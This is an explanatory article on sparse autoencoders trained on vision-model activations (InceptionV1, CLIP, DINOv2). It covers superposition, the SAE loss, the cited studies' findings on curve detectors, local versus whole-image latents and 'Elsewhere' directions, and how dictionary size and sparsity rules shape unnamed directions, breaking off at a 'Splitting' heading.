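# Unnamed directions found by sparse autoencoders in vision models

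## What a direction is and how a sparse autoencoder finds it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few vectors, called directions, from a learned collection that may hold tens of thousands. In a vision model, some directions match things people have words for, such as water, branches or a curve at a certain angle. Others, called unnamed directions, have no known short description that still holds on new images, and what they are is an open question.

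### Activations in vision models

A vision model takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes lists of numbers called activations, each for the whole image or one part of it. Each number in an activation is the output of one neuron, so an activation with 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis.

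The convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, slides small learned filters across the image. Each layer produces a grid of activations, one per image position. Researchers have studied the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, more closely than those of any other convolutional network.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives HW/P² patches (*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, 2022), so a 224 by 224 image with 14-pixel patches gives 256. The model turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and its attention layers pass information between tokens. The model also processes one extra vector, the class or CLS token, alongside the patch tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, uses this token to represent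 the whole image. An SAE's directions describe places in an image when it is applied to patch tokens, and the image as a whole when it is applied to CLS tokens.

Two families of models recur in this research, one trained with language and one without. CLIP, the family trained with language, learned from captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs and trained an image encoder together with a text encoder. In a batch of N pairs, training pulls together the vectors of the N true pairings and pushes apart those of the N² − N false pairings. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each batch had over a billion false pairings. The image encoder can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer.

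DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained on 142 million images without text. In part of the training, one copy of the network learns to match the output of another copy that receives a different crop of the same image. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) explain that they left text out because captions only approximate what an image contains, so a model that learns from them may lose the rest. Unlike CLIP's training, which favours distinctions that captions mention, DINOv2's training doesn't favour distinctions that have names. One might therefore expect more unnamed directions in DINOv2, though the training objective alone doesn't show that there are more.

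### Why single neurons are a poor unit

A vision model would be easiest to read if each neuron stood for one thing, but only some do. In *Zoom In*, an essay on reverse-engineering InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neurons that respond to curves of one orientation and to little else. They also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it isn't responding to something subtle that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, traces the observation to Szegedy and colleagues (2013), who found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random mixtures of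 neurons.

Olah and colleagues also found an example of mixing in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, from wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and has no neuron for cars alone. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still separate the two signals, and the network needs one fewer neuron. They call this superposition, which means that a network represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions.

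In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

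The pentagon also makes the interference between features easy to calculate. Neighbouring arrows stand 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour, which a later nonlinear step can filter out. Interference is worse when two features are active at once. The first and third arrows add up to 0.62 times the second, so an input with features one and three at strength 1 produces the same activation as an input with only feature two at strength 0.62. Superposition works only if such coincidences are rare, which is why sparsity matters so much in the account. Larger spaces also have far more room than the plane. A space of n dimensions fits only n perpendicular arrows, but the number of almost perpendicular ones it can fit grows exponentially with n.

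Elhage and colleagues built the features into their data by hand, and they say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Polysemanticity also doesn't prove superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose from regularization or noise, even though there were enough dimensions for all the features. In a simpler case, if a network stores two features in two dimensions at 45 degrees to the axes, both neurons respond to both features without any superposition.

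### The linear representation hypothesis

If features lie along directions rather than neurons, the task is to find the directions. The linear representation hypothesis says what kind of collection to look for. In the version that Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, apply to DINOv2, an activation x with D dimensions is a weighted sum of directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M, under three conditions:

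- There are many more directions than dimensions: M ≫ D.
- The directions are nearly orthogonal. Each has length 1, and for every pair the absolute inner product |dᵢ · dⱼ| stays below a small number ε.
- The weights are sparse. At most K of the M weights differ from zero, with K ≪ M.

The DINOv2 dictionary has 32,000 directions (M) in a 768-dimensional space (D), about 42 for every dimension. Eight of them (K) are active on a given token, or one in 4,000.

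None of these three conditions involves a person, and all three are arguably easy to meet. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call them at most necessary, and not sufficient, for directions that people can understand.

The researcher chooses M, and the training procedure enforces K. Near-orthogonality is almost automatic in a large space because the typical inner product between two random unit vectors shrinks as 1/√D, which is about 0.04 for 768 dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test bed of artificial activations with known features, starts from random vectors and finds that they are nearly orthogonal when the dimension is large, although some pairs overlap more by chance. A set of 32,000 random vectors would therefore come close to meeting the second condition even though the vectors have no meaning.

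Some versions of the hypothesis, including the one Chiaburu and colleagues adopt from earlier work, require each direction to align with a concept that humans can interpret. Any direction that stays permanently unnamed is evidence against these versions, but has no bearing on the purely geometric version. Even the geometric version fits DINOv2 only in part. Fel and colleagues found that their learned directions overlap more than the near-orthogonal ideal allows, and they treat the hypothesis as a working baseline.

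### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE searches for such a collection by trial and error. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a code z, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

The encoder first subtracts the vector b, a baseline that is usually a central value of the training activations. The matrix W_enc has M rows, one for each entry of the code z. Each row measures how strongly the centred activation points a certain way, and b_enc shifts that measurement up or down, which sets a threshold. The function σ, in the simplest case ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. The output is z, and each of its M entries is a latent. The matrix W_dec has M columns, one per latent. These columns are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. The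 decoder multiplies each column by the value of its latent, sums the results and adds b back.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the latents times a constant λ, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Many recent SAEs drop the second term and keep only the K largest latents (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). SAEs are trained on a lot of data. Gorton (2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*) sampled InceptionV1's activations at ten positions in each training image and trained on 5 billion activations, counting repeats.

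The pentagon gives a worked example. Suppose that the five decoder columns are the five arrows, each encoder row is the matching arrow times 1.45, every entry of b_enc is −0.45, and b is zero. An activation equal to the first arrow gives latent one a value of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The two neighbouring latents come out just below zero and the other two well below, so ReLU sets all four to zero and the decoder returns the first arrow exactly. Now let features one and three occur together. Their sum is 0.62 times the second arrow, so only latent two is active, at about 0.45, even though feature two is absent. Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room to avoid such collisions, but the loss doesn't rule them out. It measures only reconstruction and sparsity, not whether a latent tracks a real feature or whether anyone can understand it, so the finding that many latents are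 understandable is empirical.

### From hand-designed features to learned dictionaries

The idea of describing images with a set of small patterns is much older than the study of trained networks. For years computer vision relied on hand-designed features such as SIFT (1999), which summarised the directions of brightness changes around selected points, and HOG (2005), which did so over a regular grid. Attempts to learn the patterns from images had begun earlier, in neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field looked for patterns that could rebuild patches of natural images with only a few in use at a time. They found small, oriented, edge-like patterns that resemble what simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, covers the case that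 matters for superposition, in which the patterns overlap and outnumber the dimensions of the input. Early sparse autoencoders, around 2011 to 2014, still worked on images and again found edges. After the toy models of 2022, researchers applied the method to the activations of trained networks, first mainly in language models, and Gorton brought it to InceptionV1 in 2024. Directions learned from activations are supposed to describe the model rather than the images, and nobody can check whether they do by looking at the directions alone.

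### Unnamed directions and four explanations

A direction is unnamed if a stated labelling procedure finds no short description that predicts when its latent is active on new images. The definition has to include the procedure because a person who spends an hour with the images may find a description that a program working from captions missed.

Peng and colleagues use similar language differently when they argue that SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher could not have specified the concept in advance. Their example is "surprise", a familiar idea that might turn out to predict clicks on headlines. They also identify concepts by descriptions in natural language, which excludes any concept without a description. Studying wordless concepts requires defining a concept more broadly, as a category that a person can apply to new images, whether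 or not a word for it exists. Elhage and colleagues go further and decline to define features as properties humans understand, because a network might learn something useful that nobody yet understands.

An unnamed direction may match a concept that people have no word for. There is a precedent among the neurons of InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. These units seem to help locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. Nobody had predicted them, and they were confusing at first. Once the researchers understood the units, they could describe them in one sentence, and they coined the name "high-low frequency detectors". If an unnamed direction matches a concept like this, people who study its example images should be able to sort new images correctly, even before they can say what they are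 sorting by.

An unnamed latent may instead be one part of a larger structure. Curve detectors, for example, come in families whose members each respond to curves in one orientation and together cover all orientations. Someone who saw only one member would struggle to explain why it ignores most curves, but the whole family is easy to describe. If this explanation is right, researchers should be able to describe the latent by examining several latents together.

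An SAE's settings can also produce a direction that corresponds to nothing in the model. In a small example from Gorton, a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations split into three latents, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a heavier sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve latent weakened and the single-curve latents grew stronger. An artifact should shift or vanish when the settings change, but a real feature that the SAE captures badly could shift too.

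A direction may also be unnamed because the labelling procedure missed a label that exists. For instance, Chiaburu and colleagues use one model to describe image patches in words and a second to infer the concept from those descriptions, and they acknowledge that the first step loses visual information. In such cases, a better labeller or a person should be able to find the label.

These explanations can hold side by side in one dictionary, and sometimes for one direction, as when a labeller fails because it receives a fragment without the rest of its family. Telling them apart matters because a model's output doesn't depend on which directions have names. Suppose that a classifier computes a score by multiplying an activation with a weight vector w. With the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, the score becomes

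$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b + \sum_k z_k\,(w \cdot d_k)$$

Every active latent adds its own term to the sum. An account of the model that lists only the nameable directions omits the other terms, and if those are large, it may leave out much of what produced the score. Even the full dictionary doesn't capture everything in the activations. The one Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2 has 32,000 directions and recovers a little over 88 percent of the variance. But if an unnamed direction is an artifact of the SAE, a researcher who names it adds something to the account that the model does not contain.

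## What these dictionaries contain in CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP

The directions researchers have described represent things ranging from an arc at a certain angle to the presence of a rabbit elsewhere in the image. The directions an SAE finds depend on the model, the layer, and whether its input is patch tokens or the CLS token.

### Curves, gradients and boundaries in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues described the curve detectors of InceptionV1 in a 2020 series of articles in the journal Distill, well before anyone trained an SAE on the network. These detectors come in families that cover different orientations, and one might respond to an arc like the top of a wheel. The high-low frequency detectors, from the same series, also come in families of orientations. A sharp, furry back against a blurred lawn would activate one of these detectors, and the same picture turned upside down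 would activate another.

The Distill researchers measured the curve family by drawing artificial curves in many orientations and radii and recording how strongly each neuron responded. Gorton repeated the test in 2024 and found that no neuron responds strongly to curves at certain orientations.

Gorton trained SAEs on the network's five earliest layers, with two to eight times as many directions as neurons. In the last two of these layers, filters of different sizes are in separate branches. The SAE for the curve layer took input only from the branch with 5 by 5 filters, where earlier work had found that curve detectors were concentrated. Some of its latents closely match the known curve neurons, and others respond to the orientations that no neuron covers. Gorton plots a subset of these new curve detectors but doesn't say how many there are.

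These directions had no label before 2024 because the network spreads each one over several neurons, which hid them, although they are easy to describe in words such as "a curve at this angle". They are better evidence than most interpretable latents that SAEs find real features, because researchers could predict from the known members of the family what the missing ones should respond to. An SAE that produced arbitrary directions would be unlikely to fill those gaps.

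The SAEs also split neurons that had been hard to describe into directions that are each easier to describe. Olah and colleagues could not categorise neuron 44 in the network's second layer. Gorton's SAE splits it into latents for brightness gradients in several orientations, for colour contrast, and for striped patterns at a given angle. In the curve layer, one neuron responds to boundaries and prefers those with fur on one side. The SAE appears to replace it with a general boundary detector and a detector for furry boundaries, both in the same orientation. It is less clear whether InceptionV1 itself treats furry boundaries as a separate feature, since an SAE with spare latents could draw that distinction on its own.

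Gorton looked at images from ten levels of each latent's activation. Looking only at the strongest activations can make a latent seem more coherent than it is. Gorton suspects that the paper's examples reflect a general trend but does not try to defend this systematically, and the paper does not give the share of latents that remained unclear.

Some obscure latents may be fragments of directions that span more than one branch of a layer, because the SAE was attached to only one branch. In a follow-up in the same paper, Gorton trained an SAE on all branches of the curve layer together. Even the most specialised latent had about a fifth of its positive weight outside the 5 by 5 branch, and some had nearly all of it outside.

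### How many directions a CLIP patch needs

The first SAEs on CLIP's image encoder, in 2024, used only the CLS token. They found directions for pixelation, taxidermy, photographs from the 1950s and animals eating other animals. All of these have short names even though no single object defines them. But in one of these dictionaries, most latents were rarely active, and the images that activated them came from unrelated classes. The encoder rows of these latents also pointed in almost the same direction, which suggests a training fault rather than thousands of concepts that lack names.

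In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of CLIP-B/32, a version of CLIP with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Each dictionary has 49,152 directions for 768 dimensions, and about 500 or more latents are active on each patch token. SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a language model, reach a comparable reconstruction with 12 to 74 active latents per token.

Joseph and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for the difference. Images may pack information more densely than text does. CLS tokens and patch tokens may need different levels of sparsity. The training methods come from language research, and methods designed for vision might reduce the number of active latents. Finally, a patch is a large unit. CLIP-B/32 has 50 tokens per image, so 500 active latents per token make 25,000 active entries per image. This total falls within the range for GPT-2, whose full context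 of 1,024 tokens has between 12,000 and 76,000 active entries, at 12 to 74 per token.

The evaluation tables in *Prisma* suggest a further reason, the quality of reconstruction the researchers aimed for. In the SAEs for patch tokens alone, the sparsity penalty λ is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ at eleven of the twelve layers, and these SAEs explain 99 percent of the variance with roughly 750 to 1,000 active latents. At the remaining layer, λ is 10⁻⁴, and the SAE explains 72 percent with 89 latents. On CLS tokens, SAEs with a fixed 64 latents explain between 84 and 96 percent. The DINOv2 dictionary from *Into the Rabbit Hull* explains 88 percent with eight. These figures come from different models and layers, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that explaining the last 10 or 20 percent of the variance takes hundreds of latents per patch.

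Both ends of this range cause problems for anyone who wants to name directions. If 500 latents are active, describing one patch completely takes 500 labels. Eight active latents give a short description, but it omits whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. A tight limit may also force unrelated things into one latent. Joseph and colleagues still found polysemantic latents in SAEs with 64 and 128 active latents, which they take as a hint that vision needs more active latents. A dense code can be useful, though. They cite an SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, in which more than 122,000 latents are active on a single CLS token, and people have used it effectively to steer generated images.

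The same tables show that the share of latents that are ever active depends heavily on the choice of token. In the SAEs with an L1 penalty trained on CLS tokens alone, it is below 5 percent in the first four layers and above 99 percent in the last two. For patch tokens it generally falls, from 100 percent in the first layer to 56 percent in the last, with some exceptions in between. Joseph and colleagues read this as information moving from the patches to the CLS token. A dictionary trained on early CLS tokens therefore has little to describe, and one trained on late patch tokens may miss some of the information CLIP has extracted from the image.

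### Local and whole-image latents in CLIP

A latent labeled "dog" could be responding to the whole animal or only to a bit of fur. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) call this difference information scope and measure it without labels.

Their idea comes from outlier tokens in large vision transformers. These are a few patch tokens, mostly on plain background, whose vectors become far longer than the rest. Earlier work found that they lose detail about their own patch and carry information about the whole image instead. When Ro and colleagues shifted images by one patch, the outliers jumped to other places. They reasoned that when the frame shifts, a latent tied to local content should stay on that content, while one tied to the whole image may not.

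The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) turns this into a number for each latent:

1. Take the five images on which the latent is most strongly active.
2. Enlarge each image by one row and one column of patches, and cut out two crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. In CLIP-B/16, which has a grid of 14 by 14 patches, the crops share 13 by 13 patches that are identical pixel for pixel. Only their positions in the grid and a thin strip of surroundings differ.
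3. Run both crops through CLIP and the SAE, and record the latent's activation on every shared patch. This gives two maps, M₁ and M₂. Scale each so that its values add up to 1.
4. Compute the earth mover's distance (EMD) between the maps. This is the least work it takes to turn one map into the other, where moving the whole map by one patch costs 1. Divide by the diagonal of the shared grid, and average over the five images.

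For a grid of p by p patches, the score of latent j is

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5\,(p-1)\sqrt{2}}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1},\,M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big)$$

A latent that stays on a dog's ear in both crops scores close to zero. If its activity moves to a patch three columns and four rows away, the distance is 5. The diagonal of a 13 by 13 grid is 18.4, so that image contributes 5/18.4, or 0.27, to the average.

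In all three CLIP models that Ro and colleagues studied, most latents form one large peak at low scores, with smaller peaks at higher scores. They set a threshold between the peaks for each model, at 0.14, 0.20 and 0.13. Then they subtracted one group of latents at a time from the patch tokens and trained a linear readout on what remained. The segmentation score in the table is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, in percent.

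| | CLIP-B/16 | CLIP-L/14 | CLIP-L/14-336px |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 24,576 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Latents above the threshold | 7,247 (29%) | 4,881 (15%) | 10,445 (32%) |
| ImageNet accuracy, all latents kept | 74.8 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet accuracy, high-score latents removed | 75.5 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| ImageNet accuracy, low-score latents removed | 64.9 | 78.3 | 82.9 |
| Segmentation score, all latents kept | 25.9 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
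| Segmentation score, high-score latents removed | 26.0 | 26.4 | 24.0 |
| Segmentation score, low-score latents removed | 11.7 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Segmentation, which needs a decision for every pixel, gets much worse without the low-score latents and barely changes without the others. This fits the idea that low-score latents carry local detail. But the low-score group is two to six times larger, and Ro and colleagues report no control that removes an equally large random group, so the test isn't entirely fair. This difference in size makes the exception in the last column informative. In CLIP-L/14-336px, removing 22,323 low-score latents raises ImageNet accuracy by two points, so what remains must be very good at telling classes apart. Ro and colleagues found a similar split into low and high scores in DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3, three other families of vision transformers.

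High-score latents seem to be harder to name. In the examples that Ro and colleagues show, low-score latents activate on one kind of object or texture, while high-score latents activate across the image and their top images have less in common. For some high-score latents, the top images still share a broad theme. Ro and colleagues didn't measure how many do, so the link between scope and nameability is based on only a handful of pictures.

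The score is also limited because it measures where a latent is active, not what the latent depends on. A latent that is evenly active across every dark image would score near zero, although darkness is a property of the whole image. Conversely, a latent that is active mainly on outlier tokens will score high whatever it stands for, because the positions of those tokens vary. In CLIP-B/16, the high-score latents have a combined activation of 83 on outlier tokens and less than 2 on ordinary ones. It is reasonable to interpret such latents as "whole-image", but that interpretation depends as much on the earlier finding about outlier tokens as on the score.

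### What the DINOv2 dictionary serves

Fel and colleagues trained linear readouts on DINOv2's tokens for classification, segmentation and depth estimation, then measured which of their 32,000 directions each readout relies on. The importance of direction k is the term z_k (w · d_k) that it adds to the readout's score, averaged over many tokens. Classification uses directions from all over the dictionary. Segmentation and depth estimation each use a smaller group, whose directions resemble one another more than random pairs do.

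For many ImageNet classes, the directions most important for classification include one for the object and one that Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" direction. In a photo of a rabbit, the Elsewhere latent is active across the surroundings but not on the rabbit. If the rabbit is removed, the latent becomes inactive everywhere, so it isn't a background detector. To confirm this, they covered random parts of an image 8,000 times and recorded how the latent's activation changed. The activation depended most on the region containing the animal, where the latent is inactive.

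Someone who saw only the patches where this latent is strongest would see grass, carpet and sky, with no common theme. The latent can be described as a relation between a patch and the rest of the image, which Fel and colleagues phrase as "not the object, but the object exists". They also mention a simpler interpretation, that DINOv2 spreads evidence for the class over many tokens. That would be useful because their classifier averages all the patch tokens, and evidence stored in the background survives when something hides part of the animal.

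The SAE might also be responsible for the gap on the object. Only about eight latents can be active on each patch. On the rabbit's own patches, latents for ears, fur and rabbits could fill those places, leaving no room for a latent that only means "there is a rabbit in this image". The apparent negation would then come from the sparsity limit rather than from DINOv2. Fel and colleagues don't test this, but if it's true, the gap should fill in when the SAE allows more active latents.

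Segmentation relies on directions for borders. Fel and colleagues report that the 50 most important directions for this task are all active along the outlines of objects, although a caption in their appendix says only that most are. The outlines are of very different things, such as animal ears, towers and the spines of sea urchins. Someone who labels such a direction from its top images may well mislabel it "ears" or "towers" and miss that only the edge matters.

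For depth estimation, they altered images in five ways and watched which latents changed. Warping an image disturbs its perspective, for example, and a median blur removes shadows. The latents fell into three groups:

- Perspective: latents that respond to converging lines and change when the image warps.
- Shadows: latents that respond to soft gradients of light and to cast shadows, and change mainly under the median blur.
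- Texture: latents that respond where fine detail gives way to smooth areas, and change under both kinds of blur.

Many latents react to several of the alterations, so the groups overlap. The texture group resembles the high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1, and Fel and colleagues cite the Distill article on those detectors when discussing this group. Neither study compared the two sets of detectors directly, but if the resemblance holds across two such different networks, the feature, which had no name before 2020, isn't a quirk of one of them.

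Other directions depend more on the token than on what is in the image. The DINOv2 model in this study has 261 tokens: 256 for patches, one CLS token and four registers. Registers are extra tokens where the network can store information about the whole image. For each latent, Fel and colleagues averaged the activation at each token over 1.4 million images, then computed the entropy of the result. The entropy is zero if the latent is active at only one token and about 8 bits if it is equally active at all of them.

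Most latents are active fairly evenly across the image. Some are active only on the left side or only along the bottom, whatever the picture shows. These could reflect the position signal that every transformer needs, or photographers' tendency to put the ground at the bottom. One latent is active on the CLS token in every image and nowhere else, and seems only to mark that token.

Hundreds of latents are active only on registers. The examples Fel and colleagues present respond to properties of a whole photo, such as motion blur, lighting style, light rippling through water, and wide-angle lens distortion. The high-score latents in CLIP may play a similar role, since CLIP has no registers and seems to store such information in its outlier tokens. Neither group checked this.

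### Kinds of direction that are hard to name

Researchers have named many of the directions above, but seldom just by looking at the patches where a latent is strongest. The directions fall into five overlapping kinds, according to what makes them hard to name. Motion blur, for instance, is both a low-level property and a property of the whole image.

| Kind | What a person might see | Published count |
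|---|---|---|
| Low-level transitions | A curve at one angle; sharp texture next to a blur; the outline of an ear | No total. Fel and colleagues find borders in all 50 of the directions most important for segmentation. |
| Position | Activity at the left edge of every image | Fel and colleagues count three latents that are active very often and track position, and one that only marks the CLS token. They give no number for those limited to one region. |
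| Whole-image context | Motion blur, lighting, artistic style | "Hundreds" on DINOv2's registers, according to Fel and colleagues. Ro and colleagues count 4,881 to 10,445 high-score latents per CLIP model. |
| "Everything except" | Grass and sky, but only when a rabbit is present | None |
| Mixtures with no visible theme | Unrelated images | None |

None of these is a strict count of unnamed directions, because none of the studies applied a labelling procedure to the whole dictionary and checked the labels on new images. Some of the latents in the table would probably pass such a check easily, since "motion blur" is a good label.

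No count is available for the "everything except" kind, and the sources conflict on how common it is. According to the paper, Elsewhere directions appear for many ImageNet classes, but in a later blog post Fel and colleagues say that one tends to appear for each class. Their published examples come from a few animals, such as the rabbit, the fox and the cat. If every class had its own, there would be about 1,000, or 3 percent of the dictionary.

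Researchers needed an extra step to describe each of the first four kinds. Gorton drew artificial curves, and Fel and colleagues covered parts of images, blurred them, or averaged over positions. A person or program that only captions the top patches takes none of these steps. Many directions of these kinds could therefore look nameless because of the labelling method, or because each is one member of a family.

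Mixtures are different, because nobody knows of an extra step that would explain them. They are also the hardest to count, since "no visible theme" depends on who is looking. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, come closest to an objective test. They trained SAEs on the CLS token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model and compared the latents with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. For each latent, they found the smallest WordNet category containing every ImageNet class that activates it. The latent's coverage is the share of that category's ImageNet classes that activate it. A latent that is active only on ImageNet's two whales, the grey whale and the killer whale, has a coverage of 100 percent. If it is also active on aircraft carriers, the smallest common category includes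 most of ImageNet, and coverage drops below 1 percent.

Of 491,520 latents, 479 have a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original neurons. At layer 36, Olson and colleagues found 90 latents that exactly match a category of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments, warships, or sharks and rays. At layer 24, most latents respond either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. The second group comes closest to a published observation of mixtures on a large scale, but the paper shows it in a plot without giving a number.

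A count based on WordNet would overstate how many latents lack a theme, because WordNet groups things by what they are, not by how they look. Photos that are blurred, taken at dusk or taken from below come from every class. A latent for any of these features would therefore span dissimilar classes and have a coverage close to zero, as would a latent with no theme.

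## How dictionary size and sparsity create directions

Before training an SAE, a researcher chooses which activations to use, how many latents to allow and how to keep most of them at zero. These choices don't change the vision model, but they determine which directions give the lowest loss. Some unnamed directions may therefore result from these choices.

### Activations and dictionary size

An SAE for CLS tokens receives one activation per image, so a limit of 32 active latents applies to the whole photo. A tight limit then favours directions that combine things in the same photo, such as a beach and a parasol. On patch tokens, the limit applies to each patch, so a tight limit favours combinations within a patch, such as an eye and the fur around it.

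Researchers can also average the patch tokens, which hides small objects. A signal of strength 1 on one of 196 patches has a strength of about 0.005 in the average, so a direction for it would hardly reduce the error. Training on CLS and patch tokens together can similarly hide information found only in the CLS token. The SAEs in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) take in CLIP's CLS token and its 196 patch tokens. If every token counts equally, patches make up 99.5 percent of the training data, so a direction that only CLS tokens need barely lowers the loss.

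The dictionary size limits how specialised the directions can become. How much an extra latent lowers the loss depends on how common a pattern is and how badly the SAE reconstructs it. Suppose a pattern in 10 percent of activations leaves a squared error of 0.5, and a pattern in 0.1 percent leaves an error of 9. A latent that removes the first error lowers the average squared error by 0.05, while one that removes the second lowers it by 0.009. A growing dictionary may therefore gain several latents for variants of a common concept before it gains one for a rare concept.

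### What the sparsity rules reward

Researchers use at least six rules to keep codes sparse:

- **L1 penalty.** The penalty, λ times the sum of the latent values, rewards a small total, not a small number of latents, since two latents at 1 cost as much as one at 2. It also shrinks every value: with λ = 1, a latent that would reconstruct its input best at 5 settles at 4.5.
- **TopK.** Because the SAE simply keeps the K largest values, large values cost nothing, and using fewer than K latents brings no reward.
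- **BatchTopK.** The SAE keeps K values per input on average over a batch of inputs. A crowded scene can have 50 active latents if a plain one has 14.
- **JumpReLU.** Each latent has its own learned threshold. Values above it pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The loss includes a fixed charge for every active latent, whatever its value.
- **Matryoshka.** The SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, for instance with only its first 256 latents, then with its first 512, and so on. This rewards putting widely useful directions first. Another version nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size.
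- **Matching pursuit.** The SAE picks the direction that fits the activation best, subtracts its contribution, and picks the next direction to fit what is left. This rewards directions that add something new to those already picked.

*AbsTopK* (2025) relates three of these rules mathematically. ReLU with an L1 penalty limits the sum of the values, while JumpReLU and TopK limit the number of nonzero values, which enforces sparsity more strongly.

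The rules also differ in when a latent can be active. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out how concepts must be arranged for each rule to find them. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, regardless of the other latents. It can capture a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else.

With TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents. Suppose that K is 2 and that a photo gives the "grass" latent a score of 4, the "dog" latent 3 and the "ball" latent 2, so grass and dog are active. If the photo also showed a person and the "person" latent scored 5, the dog latent would drop to zero, although its own score hadn't changed. This dependence lets TopK latents follow more complicated boundaries, but it also means that a latent labeled "dog" will be inactive in some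 photos where the dog is just as clear.

TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, although some concepts take up one dimension and others several. On a very plain image, the extra latents may fit little more than noise. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no single rule suits all concepts, and that switching rules can expose some concepts and hide others.

### Composition

Composition means that one latent stands for several things that occur together. Suppose that an activation has two dimensions, with "striped" along the first axis and "yellow" along the second. A yellow, striped fish produces the activation (3, 4). An SAE can write it with two separate directions:

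$$(3, 4) = 3\,(1, 0) + 4\,(0, 1), \qquad \text{L1 cost } 3 + 4 = 7$$

It can also write it with one direction that points exactly at the fish:

$$(3, 4) = 5\,(0.6, 0.8), \qquad \text{L1 cost } 5$$

Two separate directions with strengths 4 and 3 reconstruct the input perfectly, as does a single combined direction with strength 5. Under JumpReLU, the combined direction incurs one sparsity penalty instead of two. Under TopK with K = 1, using the combined direction leaves no error, while using the stronger of the separate directions loses the 3 and leaves a squared error of 9. If the dictionary contains all three directions, matching pursuit picks the combined one first because it has the greatest strength, leaving no error. Training can thus favor a direction that mixes two things that each have a name. With K = 2, TopK can reconstruct the input equally well either way, although in a real image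 many other latents would need the second place.

The dictionary can include the mixture alongside its parts. Suppose the activations (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4) are equally common. With two latents, only the separate directions reconstruct all three exactly, with a total L1 penalty of 3 + 4 + 7 = 14. A third latent for the mixture lowers the total to 12, because (3, 4) then adds 5 instead of 7. So a larger dictionary can gain a "yellow and striped" direction even if the model stores only "yellow" and "striped".

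This seems to conflict with Gorton's experiment on InceptionV1, in which a heavier sparsity penalty weakened a latent that responded to two different curves. The results may differ because of how often the features occur together. If the data contain (3, 0) and (0, 4) but never (3, 4), the mixed direction fits the data poorly, and its best fit to (3, 0) leaves a squared error of 5.76. Two curves at very different angles probably rarely appear in the same small region of an image, so sparsity favours separate latents for them. Yellow and stripes occur together on the fish, so sparsity favours a combined latent. A researcher therefore can't assume that more sparsity makes directions easier to name.

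### Splitting

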